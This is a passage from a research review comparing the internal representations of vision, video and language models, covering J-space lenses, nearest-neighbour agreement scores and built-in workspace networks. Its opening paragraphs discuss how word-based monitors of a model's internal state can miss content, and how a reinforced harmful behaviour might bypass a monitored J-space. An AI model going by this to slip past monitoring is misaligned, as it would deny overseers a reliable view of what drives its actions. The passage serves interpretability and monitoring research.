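The same study also found content that controls the output but has no obvious name. When several panels contain the requested shape, the model has to track its place in the list, and it might do so by storing how many letters it has written, which panels it has used, or how far along the row it is. Gandikota and colleagues took the state at the comma from a run that had already used panels 2 and 4, and copied it into a run that had written nothing and whose matching panels were 1, 2, 3 and 6. If the state stored a count of two, the model would continue with panel 3, and if it stored the used panels, the model would start with panel 1. At layer 20, the model went to panel 6 in 98.4% of cases, so the copied state meant roughly "done up to panel 4".

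Nobody has reported applying a J-lens to that state. The lens might show something like "fourth", but the model uses a place in the picture, which need not have a word. A robot's grip, the path of its arm or the exact line a model is about to draw would be even harder to describe in a short list of tokens. Huang and Wang note that object names and attribute words only partly describe shape and texture, and suggest reading internal states out as images, video or audio.

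A list can also leave out content that does have a word. For the Canadian flag, "maple" had the third-largest weight among the directions that Huang and Wang used to reconstruct the model's state, but it ranked only 116th in the lens's list, so someone checking the top ten words would have missed it. A list also doesn't show how its items relate. "Knife", "hand" and "bread" could describe a robot cutting bread safely or one about to cut a hand.

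Movement is also harder to monitor, because robots repeat many actions until they are routine. Claude's automatic skills largely bypass the J-space, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could do the same if training had reinforced it enough. They don't claim that monitoring the J-space is sufficient even for a model that only writes. Before relying on a word-based monitor for a robot, developers could edit the model's state to change the words the monitor reads, then check whether the arm moves differently. If it doesn't, the monitor is not reading what controls the arm.

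## Comparing concepts across separately trained vision and language models

When researchers join an image encoder to a language model, it is hard to tell which of the two supplied the concepts they find. Another approach is to give photographs to a network trained on images and their captions to a separate network trained on text, then check whether both represent the same things as similar.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that separately trained vision and language networks represent things more similarly as they improve. They argue that images and text record the same world, so capable networks approach the same statistical model of it whichever they learn from. The hypothesis concerns what networks represent, not how many of their computations use those representations, so it bears only indirectly on whether they have a shared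 hub.

### Why separate networks might agree

Huh and colleagues argue that few representations can serve many different tasks, so the more tasks a network learns, the fewer representations it can use. They add that larger networks are more likely to find the best one and tend to learn simple solutions.

They also prove convergence for an idealised world, which consists of a series of events that each have exactly one picture and one caption. Some networks learn to tell observations that occurred close together from observations picked at random. For such a network $f$, the ideal similarity between two observations $a$ and $b$ is

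$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(a\mid b)}{P(a)}+\text{constant},$$

where $P(a\mid b)$ is the chance of finding $a$ near $b$. If dogs turn up in 5% of all moments but in 20% of moments near a lead, the logarithm is $\log 4\approx1.4$. With one picture and one caption per event, these frequencies are the same in both kinds of data, so the picture network and the text network end up with the same similarities.

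In real data, pictures and words don't always carry the same information. Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and that words may not capture what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) gives a theorem that, for another family of networks, encoders of different kinds of data differ only by a rotation. It too assumes that each kind of data preserves everything about the underlying state, and *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) disputes the proof. Whether real models converge therefore has to be measured.

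### Counting shared neighbours

The usual measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each of $n$ captioned pictures, find the $k$ pictures closest to it in the vision model and the $k$ captions closest to its caption in the language model. If $N_V(i)$ and $N_L(i)$ are these two sets for item $i$, the score is the average share of neighbours that they have in common:

$$s=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_V(i)\cap N_L(i)|}{k}.$$

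Here is a made-up case with six items and $k=2$:

| Item | Nearest pictures | Nearest captions | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, sofa | 0.5 |
| Wolf | dog, cat | dog, cat | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, sofa | 0.5 |
| Sofa | cat, dog | cat, dog | 1 |
| Bus | train, sofa | train, dog | 0.5 |
| Train | bus, sofa | bus, wolf | 0.5 |

The score is $4/6\approx0.67$, compared with an average of $k/(n-1)=2/5=0.4$ for two unrelated models. This baseline is high because there are so few items to choose from.

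Huh and colleagues measured agreement on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using ten neighbours for each. They compared every layer of each vision model with every layer of each language model and kept the best score for each pair of models. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. In a separate test, more detailed captions also raised agreement. But the highest score was only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. They left open whether the remaining disagreement was noise or a real difference between the models.

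### How much of the agreement survives

Part of the original trend came from the way researchers measured it. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 give 768 pairs of layers, and the best of 768 scores will be fairly high even if the models have nothing in common. Deeper models get more chances. Wider models also score higher on measures that compare all the similarities at once, even when the data are random. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and repeating the whole search each time. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffled searches exceed, the corrected score is

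$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour score. More capable language models increasingly matched vision models in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the items are. The same pattern appeared when they compared language models with video encoders, provided the encoders were large enough.

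Agreement between models also depends on how many pictures are compared. In a collection of 1,024, the closest match to a car may be some other vehicle, and two models can agree on it because the collection has nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the collection to 15 million. A vision model's closest match could then be a car in the same pose, while a language model's could be a caption about the same make of car in any pose. With ten neighbours, the score for DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still well above chance, but pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept their agreement as the collection grew. Agreement between vision and language models also stayed stable when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the collection. They conclude that training on pictures and training on text produce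 the same broad categories but different arrangements within them. They also found that the gain in agreement from using a stronger language model levels off among recent models.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces that levelling-off partly to poor captions. The researchers measured 21 language models' agreement with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and correlated it with the models' accuracy on a broad knowledge exam. The correlation was 0.46 using the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 using careful descriptions people had written for another set of photographs. It was still 0.59 after the researchers cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so detail alone doesn't explain the difference. Agreement did not correlate significantly with scores on grade-school maths problems, which suggests that it reflects shared knowledge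 about things more than general ability.

With the better captions, the nearest-neighbour score passed 0.3, higher than the score between CLIP's own image and text encoders. Two models trained on the same kind of data scored about 0.5. But Herbst and colleagues used samples of 1,024 pictures, so they didn't answer the objection about finer detail.

The evidence on that point conflicts. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) allows several captions per picture and several pictures per caption, and reports agreement on subtle distinctions that match human judgements. Koepke and colleagues, however, found that allowing several matches lowers the nearest-neighbour score. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues report that no linear map can fully align existing vision and language representations.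 They attribute the misalignment to the data and expect it to persist in larger models. Overall, there is good evidence that vision and language models agree on broad categories, but not that they share a single representation.

### Comparing directions by their effect on the output

All these studies compare where models place their inputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow compare the directions that push models towards particular outputs. They use the name J-space for the whole arrangement of J-lens vectors, whereas Gurnee and colleagues reserve it for sparse, non-negative mixtures of them. Their main models differ in how much language went into them:

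| Models | Training data | Any text in training? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 language models | Text, plus images for the larger Gemma 3 models | Yes |
| 19 vision transformers | ImageNet photographs, each with one of 1,000 category numbers | No |
| 8 video classifiers | Clips, each with one of 400 action numbers | No |
| V-JEPA 2 with its classifier | Unlabelled video for the encoder, numbered actions for the classifier | No |
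| Qwen3-VL and SDXL | Images and text together | Yes |

For the image classifiers, the researchers used category scores in place of word scores and averaged the Jacobian over the patches of 1,000 photographs. This gave each category number its own J-lens vector. The researchers then labelled category 386 "elephant" so that they could pair its vector with a language model's J-lens vector for that word, which the image classifier never received.

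#### Fitting a rotation

Two models may arrange their concepts in the same way but use different coordinates. A rotation can then carry one arrangement onto the other without changing any length or angle. (Reflections also count as rotations here.) If $v_t^A$ and $v_t^B$ are the vectors for concept $t$ in models A and B, after subtracting each model's average, the researchers look for the rotation

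$$R=\arg\min_{R^\top R=I}\;\sum_{t}\lVert R\,v_t^A-v_t^B\rVert^2 .$$

When the models have different numbers of dimensions, the rotation acts only on a subspace that the two can match.

In a made-up two-dimensional example that leaves out the averages, model A represents "dog" as $(1,0)$ and "wolf" as $(0.8,0.6)$, while model B represents them as $(0,1)$ and $(-0.6,0.8)$. A quarter turn, which sends $(x,y)$ to $(-y,x)$, maps A's vectors for both words exactly onto B's. If A's vector for "bus" is $(0,1)$, the same turn predicts $(-1,0)$ for "bus" in B, although nobody used that word to find the turn. If B's actual vector for "bus" is close to that prediction, the match between the models extends beyond the words used to find the turn.

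For each image classifier and language model, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on nearly 600 category names and tested it on 120 others. They left out of the fit any names that were close relatives of the test categories in WordNet. They then added each rotated vector to every patch of 500 photographs and measured the change in the target category's score, relative to the average change for the other categories. They also ran the test in the other direction, from image classifiers to language models. The averages across all 437 pairs of models, in units of log-odds, were:

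| Vector added | Language model to image classifier | Image classifier to language model |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated from the other model | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Mapped by the best linear map | 3.68 | 3.66 |
| Rotated after shuffling the names | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| The receiving model's own vector | 13.5 | 15.7 |

An increase of 3.10 multiplies the target's odds by about 20, and the effect was positive in both directions for every pair. Networks that learned from words and networks that learned from photographs and category numbers therefore share something in how they arrange categories.

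However, the rotated vectors had only 23% and 20% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. In a version with the linear map and a later layer, the target rose on average from 495th to 94th among the 1,000 categories, so it usually did not become the classifier's answer. About two-thirds of the increase also went to the target's siblings in WordNet. For example, a push towards one breed of dog would also raise the scores of other breeds. The target scored higher than all its siblings in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. This fits the finding by Koepke and colleagues that vision and language share broad categories more than detail.

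The J-lens vectors also did not carry clearly more than ordinary internal states do. When the researchers rotated each concept's average internal state instead of its J-lens vector, it had 26% and 44% of the effect of the receiving model's own average state.

#### The output layer and word statistics

A J-lens vector begins at the output, so two models could agree simply because their output layers do. Murphy and Brostow checked this on language models. They measured agreement between the two arrangements on a scale where unrelated models score about 0 and identical ones score 1:

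| J-lens vectors computed with | Agreement between language-model families |
|---|---|
| Trained layers | 0.78 |
| No layers, only the output weights | 0.64 |
| Layers with random weights | 0.57 |

The score is high with random layers because the residual stream passes the output directions back almost unchanged. Training the layers increases the agreement, but much of the 0.78 comes from the output weights.

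Simple word statistics account for some of the transfer as well. The researchers took the difference between a language model's vectors for "elephant" and "dog", rotated it and added it to the patches of a dog photograph in Qwen3-VL. The model then output "elephant". Across 24 pairs of objects and four language models, such edits produced the new object's name in 87% of tests. When the researchers edited only half of a picture of two dogs, the answer usually changed for that half alone. But vectors from GloVe, an older method that counts which words occur near one another, succeeded in 51% of tests. Qwen3-VL had also learned from pictures and text together, so these results provide little evidence about separately trained models.

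#### Encoders that learned without labels

DINOv2 and DINOv3 provide a stricter test than the ImageNet classifiers because they were trained without category labels. Murphy and Brostow froze 14 of these encoders and trained a linear classifier on top of each. They then compared the encoders with the language models, using a nearest-neighbour score adjusted so that chance is 0. The encoders' ordinary states scored 0.215. Their J-lens vectors scored 0.140, below the 0.174 that the same encoders reached with random weights in their layers.

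So these encoders place many of the same things near one another as language models do, but a lens through an added classifier doesn't find a matching set of directions. Murphy and Brostow think that agreement in J-space requires a network trained all the way through to a meaningful output. CLIP is weak independent evidence for that view, because most of its agreement came from its text encoder. When the researchers read image encoders through a trained text encoder, those with random weights agreed with one another about as well as trained ones.

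V-JEPA 2 makes the explanation less certain. Its encoder learned to predict hidden parts of videos without labels, and its developers later trained a classifier with four attention layers on top of the frozen encoder. V-JEPA 2's J-lens vectors agreed with those of ordinary video classifiers as closely as the ordinary classifiers agreed with one another. Giving the encoder random weights sharply reduced this agreement, so it depended partly on what the encoder had learned. A single linear layer may be too simple to extract the relevant structure, or encoders may learn something from video that they don't learn from still pictures.

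#### Video models

The video classifiers agreed with one another much more strongly than the image classifiers did with language models. They included R(2+1)D-18, a convolutional network with no attention. Murphy and Brostow fitted rotations between models on 318 actions and tested them on 80 others. A rotated vector made the target action the receiving model's top answer in 48–68% of clips on average, depending on the types of network and the dataset. With shuffled actions, the figure was at most 0.2%.

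A classifier can recognise many of these actions from a single frame, for example by spotting a guitar. The researchers therefore repeated the test on Something-Something v2, a dataset of actions such as pushing an object from left to right. The rotations still worked on this dataset, even though shuffling the frames greatly reduced accuracy. This suggests that the common structure can include movement as well as the appearance of objects.

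The video classifiers' J-lens vectors also agreed with those of five text-only language models on 40 shared action names. In every pair of models, the agreement was greater than when the names were shuffled. This comparison did not involve steering, so it is weaker evidence than the image results.

### Agreement without a hub

These results make it likely that models of pictures, video and text learn some of the same content. One plausible reason is that their training data describe the same world, so dogs resemble wolves more than buses in both photographs and prose. Another is that people decided what to photograph, wrote the captions and drew up the categories. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that developers' preference for human-like systems could produce convergence. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure does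 not by itself establish that two models represent the same thing.

Even if they do, they may use it differently. Imagine two networks that each look at a photograph, name the object, estimate its distance and predict whether it will move. Both compute the same internal code $c$ for the object, with goats close to sheep and far from tractors. In the network with a hub, all three answers depend on that code:

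$$\text{name}=f_1(c),\qquad \text{distance}=f_2(c,\text{pixels}),\qquad \text{movement}=f_3(c,\text{pixels}).$$

In the other network, only the name does. The computations for distance and movement each recognise the object again for themselves:

$$\text{name}=f_1(c),\qquad \text{distance}=g_2(\text{pixels}),\qquad \text{movement}=g_3(\text{pixels}).$$

A nearest-neighbour comparison of $c$ gives a perfect score of 1. The J-lens vectors for the names match too, because $f_1$ is the same in both networks. But only the first network broadcasts the object's identity. Replacing "goat" with "tractor" in $c$ can change all three of its answers, whereas in the second network it changes only the name.

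Two networks could also each have a hub without agreeing with each other. One might arrange its shared code by shape and the other by use, so that a saucer lies near a frisbee in the first and near a cup in the second. The networks would agree on few neighbours, even though many computations in each might rely on its shared code.

Murphy and Brostow's steering experiments go further than a comparison of neighbours by showing that the transferred directions affect the output. But the image classifiers produce only category scores, so the experiments can't show whether other computations, such as estimating distance, would also use the "elephant" direction.

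## Separating the effect of language from other causes

If a network that only classifies pictures had no hub, the reason might be that it has just one task, not that it was not trained on language. Language models differ from it in their data, outputs, range of tasks and often their design, and any of these differences could explain why they have a hub.

### Five explanations

The simplest explanation is that training on text produces the hub. Words are ready-made units that keep roughly the same meaning in many contexts, so a network trained to predict them might learn to store concepts in an equally reusable form. Later training as an assistant can't be the cause, because Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space in a base model that had only learned to predict text. They don't know when it appears during text training or how it depends on the model's size.

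Gurnee and colleagues give two other explanations, both for why the hub consists of words: a language model's outputs are words, and its inputs and outputs have the same format. Neither explains why a network would need a hub, but both lead to predictions about a wordless hub.

Another possible cause is the design of transformers, in which all the layers share the residual stream. Sharing the stream probably makes a hub easier to form, but it probably isn't the reason one forms. The stream carries every direction equally well, yet Claude's feedforward layers respond far more strongly to J-lens vectors than to random directions, so training must have favoured those directions for some other reason. If the shared stream were enough to produce a hub, a vision transformer trained only to sort photographs should also have one.

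The remaining explanation is that a shared format saves work by letting many tasks reuse the same intermediate results. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model uses the J-space when it has to pass a result to whichever circuit the context requires, and bypasses it when the processing is automatic. They think learning systems may converge on this structure under "the right computational pressures". Dehaene and Naccache similarly suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution for flexible processing, which brains and machines both reach when they have to chain steps of reasoning, reuse results and report on what they are doing.

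An experiment that Dehaene and Naccache describe fits this account. Claude read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, then had to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for the implied country from the early workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name that country. But when Claude had to name a different country, the removal made it about five times as likely to give the implied one instead. So Claude could follow the obvious association without that vector, but needed it to use the same concept less automatically.

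The five explanations make different predictions about a model that learns without words:

| Explanation | Prediction for a wordless model | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language data | No hub, or a much weaker one | A clear hub in a model trained only on images |
| Word outputs | Any hub resembles the model's own outputs | Shared directions unrelated to those outputs |
| Inputs and outputs in the same format | A clearer hub when the model fills in image patches than when it names categories | Equally clear hubs in both |
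| Residual stream | A hub in any trained transformer, even with one task | A single-task transformer without a hub |
| Reuse across tasks | A hub when many tasks need the same intermediate results | Many such tasks and no hub |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Reuse might lead a network to form a hub while its outputs determine the hub's format. Language data and reuse are also hard to separate, because predicting text involves many different tasks, such as arithmetic, translation and guessing somebody's motives. Text might therefore matter only because it contains so many tasks, in which case a sufficiently varied set of visual tasks could have the same effect.

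Language models might be organised like brains because they learn to predict text written by people, who often wrote out their reasoning step by step. The resemblance therefore doesn't settle whether different learning systems converge on the same solution. A hub in a network trained on unlabelled pictures would be more independent evidence that they do.

### Networks with a workspace built in

If reuse makes a hub worthwhile, giving a network a hub should improve its performance even on tasks without words. In *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) tested this mainly on visual tasks, using the system whose components Butlin and colleagues hesitated to call specialised. In an ordinary transformer, every position can fetch information directly from every other. Goyal and colleagues replaced these direct exchanges with a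 small set of memory slots that all the components share.

Let the rows of $M$ be the contents of the slots and the rows of $R$ the states of the components. To write to the workspace, each slot produces a query and each component produces a key and a value:

$$M \leftarrow \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(MW_q)(RW_k)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)RW_v .$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the $W$ matrices contain learned weights. The attention weights for each slot add up to 1, so the components compete, and a stricter version lets only the few with the highest scores write. Because the queries come from what the slots already hold, the current contents influence what enters next, as the selection condition requires. Each component $k$ then reads from all the slots:

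$$h_k \leftarrow h_k+\sum_j s_{kj}\,v_j ,$$

where $v_j$ is the value from slot $j$ and $s_{kj}$ is how well that slot matches the component's own query.

The gains varied. In a task that required following a hidden object through a video, accuracy rose only from 70.83% to 71.33%, and the reported uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap. In Atari games, networks trained on one game and then on another did better on both if they had a workspace, with a median performance ratio of 1.13 for the first game and 1.11 for the second. The clearest improvement came in predicting the paths of bouncing balls:

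| Workspace slots | Separation of the balls (higher is better) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

On prediction error, a workspace with two slots did worse than no workspace, and one with ten slots did only slightly better than none. Goyal and colleagues take the decline in performance at higher numbers of slots as support for limiting the workspace's capacity. A limit may also encourage specialised parts to form. When they trained a network to generate rows of four handwritten digits and its components communicated in pairs, the same component was active for every pixel. With a workspace, one component handled the digits and two others handled different areas of the background. So a hub may help to produce specialised parts, although each needs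 separate evidence.

This design saves computation. A picture cut into 256 patches requires $256^2=65{,}536$ comparisons if every patch attends to every patch. With eight slots, writing and reading together take $2\times256\times8=4{,}096$ comparisons. The design saves this computation because the designer removed the direct connections between patches. An ordinary transformer performs all its comparisons however it organises its content, so this saving can't cause it to form a hub during training.

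Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, tested whether a workspace helps a network chain steps together. Their network adds two numbers and gives the last digit of the result. It has an input module, a module that adds one and an output module, and a small recurrent network called the router decides how much each contributes to the workspace. Leaving out the encoding steps, the workspace at time $t$ holds

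$$w_t=g_{\text{in}}\,x_{\text{in}}+g_{\text{inc}}\,x_{\text{inc}}+g_{\text{out}}\,x_{\text{out}},$$

where each $x$ is what a module offers and the gates $g$ add up to 1. To add 3 to 2, the router should first open the input gate to load the 2, then open the increment gate three times, and finally open the output gate to give 5.

The router learned this procedure and got every sum right. In a harder version, the network received the starting number as a picture of a handwritten digit, and its accuracy was 90.0%. The researchers then trained the first version without some of the amounts to be added and tested it on those amounts. It significantly outperformed a standard recurrent network and a transformer in every condition except adding 8 after training on 1 to 7.

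The comparison favoured the workspace network, because the researchers had hand-coded its rule for adding one. Its router still had to learn how many times to apply the rule, but the other two networks had to learn the arithmetic as well. In the version with pictures, the increment module learned its own rule, but the researchers supplied the correct sequence of gates during that training. The gain therefore comes from the workspace and the ready-made parts together. Giving the transformer access to the same increment module would help separate their contributions.

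A network that adds by counting should take longer to add 9 than to add 2, and its internal state should change as it counts. The workspace network showed both patterns. The internal states of the two comparison networks hardly changed over time, which suggests that they had memorised answers. Training did not produce a step-by-step procedure in them, although they had the same task and could have benefited from one. These networks were very small and had only one kind of problem to solve, so larger networks with more varied work might behave differently.

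Whether a network uses a built-in workspace may depend on whether its modules need to exchange information. AFGW, the small language model in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, has one module that reads who holds each object and another that reads where each person is. It can answer "Where is the football?" only if information passes between them. Switching off the workspace lowered accuracy on such questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that one module could answer alone. In the network from the same study that hardly used its workspace, a single module could read all the facts.

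An ordinary network can avoid needing a shared hub by recognising an object separately for each task. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors, and merging these duplicates wouldn't reduce errors if all the answers were already correct. Limited size or a penalty on large weights could discourage duplication, so reuse best explains a hub when a network has many tasks and little spare capacity. The usefulness of a built-in hub therefore doesn't show that training would create one. Dehaene and Naccache similarly contrast the J-space, which emerged during training, with the workspace that Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen designed.

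### What brains can add

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and her colleagues have argued that the brain's language areas are largely separate from the areas it uses for reasoning. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still do arithmetic or play chess, so adults can reason flexibly without much of their language areas. But these people spoke normally for years before the damage, and language may have helped to build abilities that later worked without it. Similarly, a model could depend on text during training even if its hub later processed pictures, and the language-data explanation concerns what a network learns from.

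Animals avoid this difficulty because they never learn a human language. Dehaene and Naccache attribute a workspace to animals as well as people, and regard ignition as a signature of conscious access in both. They also point to trace conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event, such as a tone, predicts another, such as a puff of air. Learning can occur without awareness if the events overlap, but Dehaene and Naccache say it requires conscious access if a second or two separates them, because the brain has to keep the first event active until the second arrives. However, only people can tell an experimenter whether they noticed the connection, so applying this conclusion to other animals is an inference.

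Recordings from monkeys provide more direct evidence on parts of a workspace. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) describes attention as the policy that admits information to the workspace and working memory as the ability to keep it there. It cites recordings by Panichello and Buschman as evidence that the two share largely overlapping neural mechanisms. The theory requires a common mechanism for selecting information, but it also requires the selected information to reach many different processors, which this evidence doesn't show. If monkeys have a full workspace, a brain doesn't need language to develop one. A transformer trained on images might still need language, because it lacks a monkey's body, feedback loops and evolutionary history, which could provide other reasons for a hub to form.

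Language might also have changed a workspace that already existed. Dehaene and Naccache propose that the human workspace acquired something like an internal language of symbols during evolution. They were intrigued that activity in Claude's J-space is "spiky", meaning that it has more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. One would expect this if a continuous system were imitating discrete symbols. If activity along the shared directions in an image-only network were just as spiky, language would not be needed to explain the spikiness. A researcher would have to compare them with the network's other directions, since those could be just as spiky.

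In *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025) compared brains directly with vision and language models. They used brain scans of eight people taken while they looked at thousands of photographs and tried to spot repeats. For each of 360 brain regions, they measured how much the response differed between the two pictures in every pair. They did the same for the layers of 37 models, giving vision models the pictures and language models the captions, and then correlated the brain differences with the model differences.

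Three groups of brain regions, called hubs, organised the pictures most consistently across people: the early visual cortex, a group on the underside of the brain that represented the layout of scenes, and a group towards the side that responded mainly to people and animals. Vision models matched all three. Language models matched mainly the third, and did so better than vision models. The distinction between living and non-living content accounted for much of what people shared in the third hub. Removing the main dimension of variation, which corresponded to this distinction, reduced agreement between people by 30.4% in that hub, compared with 8.0% in the early visual cortex and 3.7% in the layout regions.

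"Hub" means something different in that study, because the researchers did not test whether many processes use the contents of these regions. Their results are relevant to what a wordless hub might contain. A network trained on pictures could learn about the layout of a scene in a form that language models largely lack, so a search limited to concepts with names might miss it. But the match between these regions and language models may depend on fairly crude information about which things a caption mentions. A language model's first layer already largely predicted how well the model matched the region for people and animals. All eight participants also had language, so their brains can't show which parts of this organisation would have developed without it.

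### Training matched networks

None of the studies above varied the type of data and the range of tasks separately while keeping everything else the same. A suitable experiment would train networks of the same design and size in four groups: text with many tasks, text with one task, images with many tasks and images with one task.

A program could generate simple scenes and present each one as either a picture or a written description. Photographs and ordinary prose would be harder to match, because a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. The image and language networks would answer the same questions, such as which object is nearest, which objects match and whether one would fit inside another. The researchers would use code numbers for both the questions and the answers, so that neither introduced words into the image networks.

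Suppose the researchers then scored every network from 0, for no sign of a hub, to 1, for a clear one. Here are some made-up results:

| | Many tasks | One task |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Images | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The effect of the type of data is the average difference between the rows, and the effect of task variety is the average difference between the columns:

$$\text{data}=\frac{(0.8-0.7)+(0.3-0.2)}{2}=0.1,\qquad \text{tasks}=\frac{(0.8-0.3)+(0.7-0.2)}{2}=0.5 .$$

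Text would make a small difference and variety a large one. The score of 0.7 for images with many tasks would also show that a fairly clear hub can form without text.

Averages could mislead if the two causes depended on each other. If images with many tasks scored only 0.3 and the other scores stayed the same, both average effects would be 0.3. But variety would raise the score by 0.5 for text and by only 0.1 for images, so it would produce a clear hub only in combination with text. The researchers would have to report all four scores to show this.

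Each group would also need several networks, because two training runs with the same settings can end differently. If scores within a group had a standard deviation of 0.1, five networks per group would give each effect a standard error of $0.1/\sqrt5\approx0.045$. An effect of 0.5 would be easy to detect, but an effect of 0.1 would be only a little over twice the standard error.

#### A fair score for networks with one task

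The single-task networks produce only one answer, so researchers can't score them by changing one representation and checking whether several answers change. Researchers could instead measure how widely later components respond to each direction, which works in all four groups. They could then confirm the result in the many-task networks by changing representations.

A better comparison might give every network the same number of tasks and vary only how much those tasks have in common. For example, one group of networks might learn twelve tasks that all depend on the kind of object present, while another learns twelve that each depend on a different property, such as colour, size or position. If a hub forms because tasks reuse the same information, it should appear mainly in the first group. If it appeared equally in both, having many tasks would matter for some other reason. This design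 would also distinguish a shared hub from the specialised parts that some networks develop when trained on many tasks.

#### Other differences to control

Other differences between the networks could be mistaken for an effect of language. The most obvious is size, but matching the number of weights isn't quite enough, because pictures may be harder than short descriptions for the same network. The researchers should also compare networks that have reached similar accuracy. Nobody knows how large a model must be to develop a hub, so they also need to check whether the text networks with many tasks have one. If those networks don't, the researchers can't conclude anything about language from the absence of a hub in the image networks.

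The effects of varied data are easy to confuse with the effects of varied tasks. A network with twelve tasks might see a wider range of scenes than a network with one, or train on twelve times as many examples. Giving both networks the same scenes and the same total number of training steps would prevent this, but the twelve-task network would then get less practice on each task. A second version with equal practice per task would show whether that matters. The networks should also all use the same direction of attention, since differences in it already complicate comparisons between autoregressive models and encoders.

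A separate experiment could test the effect of output format by training some networks to answer in code numbers and others to reproduce missing parts of their input, as pixels or as words. If the hub's format changed with the outputs, that would support the output explanation. The proposed comparison between models that draw and models that only view pictures would test the same idea at a larger scale. To test whether the hub depends on the residual stream, researchers could repeat the experiment with recurrent networks that have no such stream. Finding a hub in those networks would show that the stream isn't necessary. If no hub appeared, the result would be harder to interpret, because the networks might also be worse at the tasks.

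Descriptions of computer-generated scenes would be short and repetitive, while natural text contains arguments, stories, jokes and instructions. If this variety creates a hub, the experiment would underestimate the effect of language. Training a second set of networks on photographs and detailed captions would add some of this variety, but the pictures and words would no longer carry the same information.
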